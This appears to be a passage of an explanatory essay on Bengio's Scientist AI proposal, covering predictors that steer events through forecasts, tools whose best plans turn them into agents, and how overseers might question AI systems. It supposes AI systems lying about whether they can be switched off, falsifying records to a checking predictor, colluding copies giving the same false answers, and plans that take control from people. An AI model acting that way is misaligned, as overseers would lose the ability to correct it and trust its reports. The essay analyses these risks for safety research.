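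Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, and use it otherwise. The real chance is 20% if they avoid the road and 80% if they use it, so any forecast of 50% or more is too high, and any lower one is too low. The code would then choose a forecast close to 50%, because that has the smallest error, about 30 percentage points.

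Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a system could steer events using only accurate forecasts. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and publishing any probability of a right step between 25% and 75% makes that the actual probability. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to +5 could forecast a 75% chance of a right step whenever the marker was to the left of +5, and a 25% chance whenever it was to the right. The marker would then tend to drift towards +5.

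Their formal condition for a predictor without a stake in the future rules out this kind of steering, but not every kind. Left and right are mirror images in this example, so a predictor that gives a 75% chance of the marker moving right at −3 must give a 25% chance at +3. This means it can't push the marker towards +5 from both places. It could still push the marker towards zero from both, because zero is its own mirror image.

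The safety filter offers a second protection. In the bank example, publishing the 99% forecast would raise the probability of failure from 5% to 99%, so the filter would withhold it. But withholding a forecast can also affect people. If the system usually answers questions about banks and suddenly refuses one, customers may guess why. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the filter assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice.

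A conditioned language model has no incentive to prefer a 99% forecast of a bank run to a 5% one, but nothing in its training makes it choose 5% either. Telling it that nobody will read the forecast may not help much, because it would treat the statement as another clue about the document it is predicting. A system trained with curiosity might have learned to favour outputs that lead to interesting events, such as a bank run. A new predictor trained on that system's records wouldn't have that habit, but it would still need a rule for choosing between the two forecasts.

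### When the best plan is to build an agent

Asking a tool what to do raises a further problem. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI risk, imagines asking a tool for the best plan for achieving a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone the owner could hire, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that gets people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

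Suppose a hospital asks for the best way to halve its waiting times, and the tool estimates the following probabilities:

| Plan | Halves waiting times | People lose control of scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Hire more staff | 60% | 1% |
| Reorganise the clinics | 65% | 1% |
| Let the AI run the schedule | 80% | 30% |

If the tool ranks plans only by their chance of success, it will recommend letting the AI run the schedule. This can happen even if the tool has no goals and every number in the table is its actual estimate.

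One reader objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop wouldn't create an agent that carried on. The reply was that making the tool stop after it suggests a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. Another objection was that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when somebody asks the way to Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps considers only routes, while Armstrong's argument applies to a tool that can consider any plan, including plans about itself.

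The argument is weaker where Armstrong suggests that the tool might conceal its aim. A tool has no incentive to hide an unwelcome plan unless its training somehow rewarded it for getting plans adopted. Scientist AI's training rule forbids such rewards, so an overseer could ask it for both columns of the table and reject any plan with more than a 5% chance of people losing control, and the hospital would then reorganise its clinics. This works only if someone asks about control, and Bengio and colleagues admit that deciding which harms to ask about is very difficult. In 2025 they also wrote that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents.

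Conditioning gives less protection. A model that continues a consultant's report will recommend whatever it predicts the consultant would recommend, which could well be an automated scheduling system. A system that once had a curiosity reward may be worse still, because a plan that puts it in charge would also give it more to explore.

Bengio now intends to build an agent. In April 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his earlier presentations had concentrated on the non-agentic predictor and that he could have explained its relation to agency better. He wants to use the predictor first to check actions that other AI systems propose. He would then use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal while meeting a safety goal. A program that repeatedly obtained these estimates, carried out the best action and fed the result back to the predictor would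 be an agent. In the hospital example, a program would act on the table of plans instead of a manager.

Bengio believes he can extend the safety guarantees to such an agent, but the July 2026 theorem covers only the predictor. His change of emphasis also strengthens an earlier criticism. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the project, if it succeeded, would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. Critics Wiblin mentions add that the project may come too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but training a predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

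### Whom the overseers would be questioning

If agentic learning is necessary, developers will have to reward a system for the results of its choices before it knows more than they do. It may acquire goals during this training and keep them after people can no longer check its answers. Suppose its overseers then ask whether they could still switch the system off after a proposed upgrade to the power grid. A system that values finishing its projects could gain by saying yes, even if the true answer were no.

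Asking several systems the same question would help less than it seems, because their errors may not be independent. If they were, three predictors that are each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong on only one question in 1,000. Three copies of an agent with the same goal, however, could give the same false answer every time. Predictors trained on the same data would also share some mistakes, but nothing would bias those mistakes towards answers that protect the predictors.

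If agentic learning isn't necessary, developers can train a predictor first and decide later whether to give it a goal. Overseers would still face the problem of the diamond and the doctored camera, since the predictor might report what people would believe instead of what is true. Bengio and colleagues hope that their labels will teach the predictor to distinguish the two, because one fact can explain many separate reports. They accept that this is only a partial solution, since a network may contain information that it can't express in words.

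The size of the benefit from acting matters a lot for Scientist AI. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that a predictor used to check an agent has to be at least as capable as the agent. If agents learn much faster by acting, the predictor will fall behind unless it can learn from their records, which an agent with something to hide might falsify. The labels would help a little, because the predictor would treat an agent's report as a claim rather than a fact. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends backing up the predictor with other checks that are at least partly independent of it. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, a separate control could block the patch even if the predictor had judged it safe.

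A conditioned model may have no goals and still predict the words of an author who lies, so overseers would need to work out which author it is predicting by testing how its answers change when the prompt implies a different one. If developers switch off a system's curiosity reward, overseers would still be questioning the network that learned to act for that reward, and good behaviour in tests couldn't prove that its earlier behaviour had gone. If the developers had trained a separate predictor, overseers could question that instead, but they would still have to find out what the exploring system never observed, because the predictor would have learned least about those things.

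Bengio's planned agent would be safer if developers finished and tested the predictor before letting a program act on its answers. Overseers could then ask the predictor about the agent's plans, and it would have no goal that those plans could help or hinder. But developers would have to delay a useful agent during testing, and Gwern's argument about competition suggests that many firms wouldn't wait.
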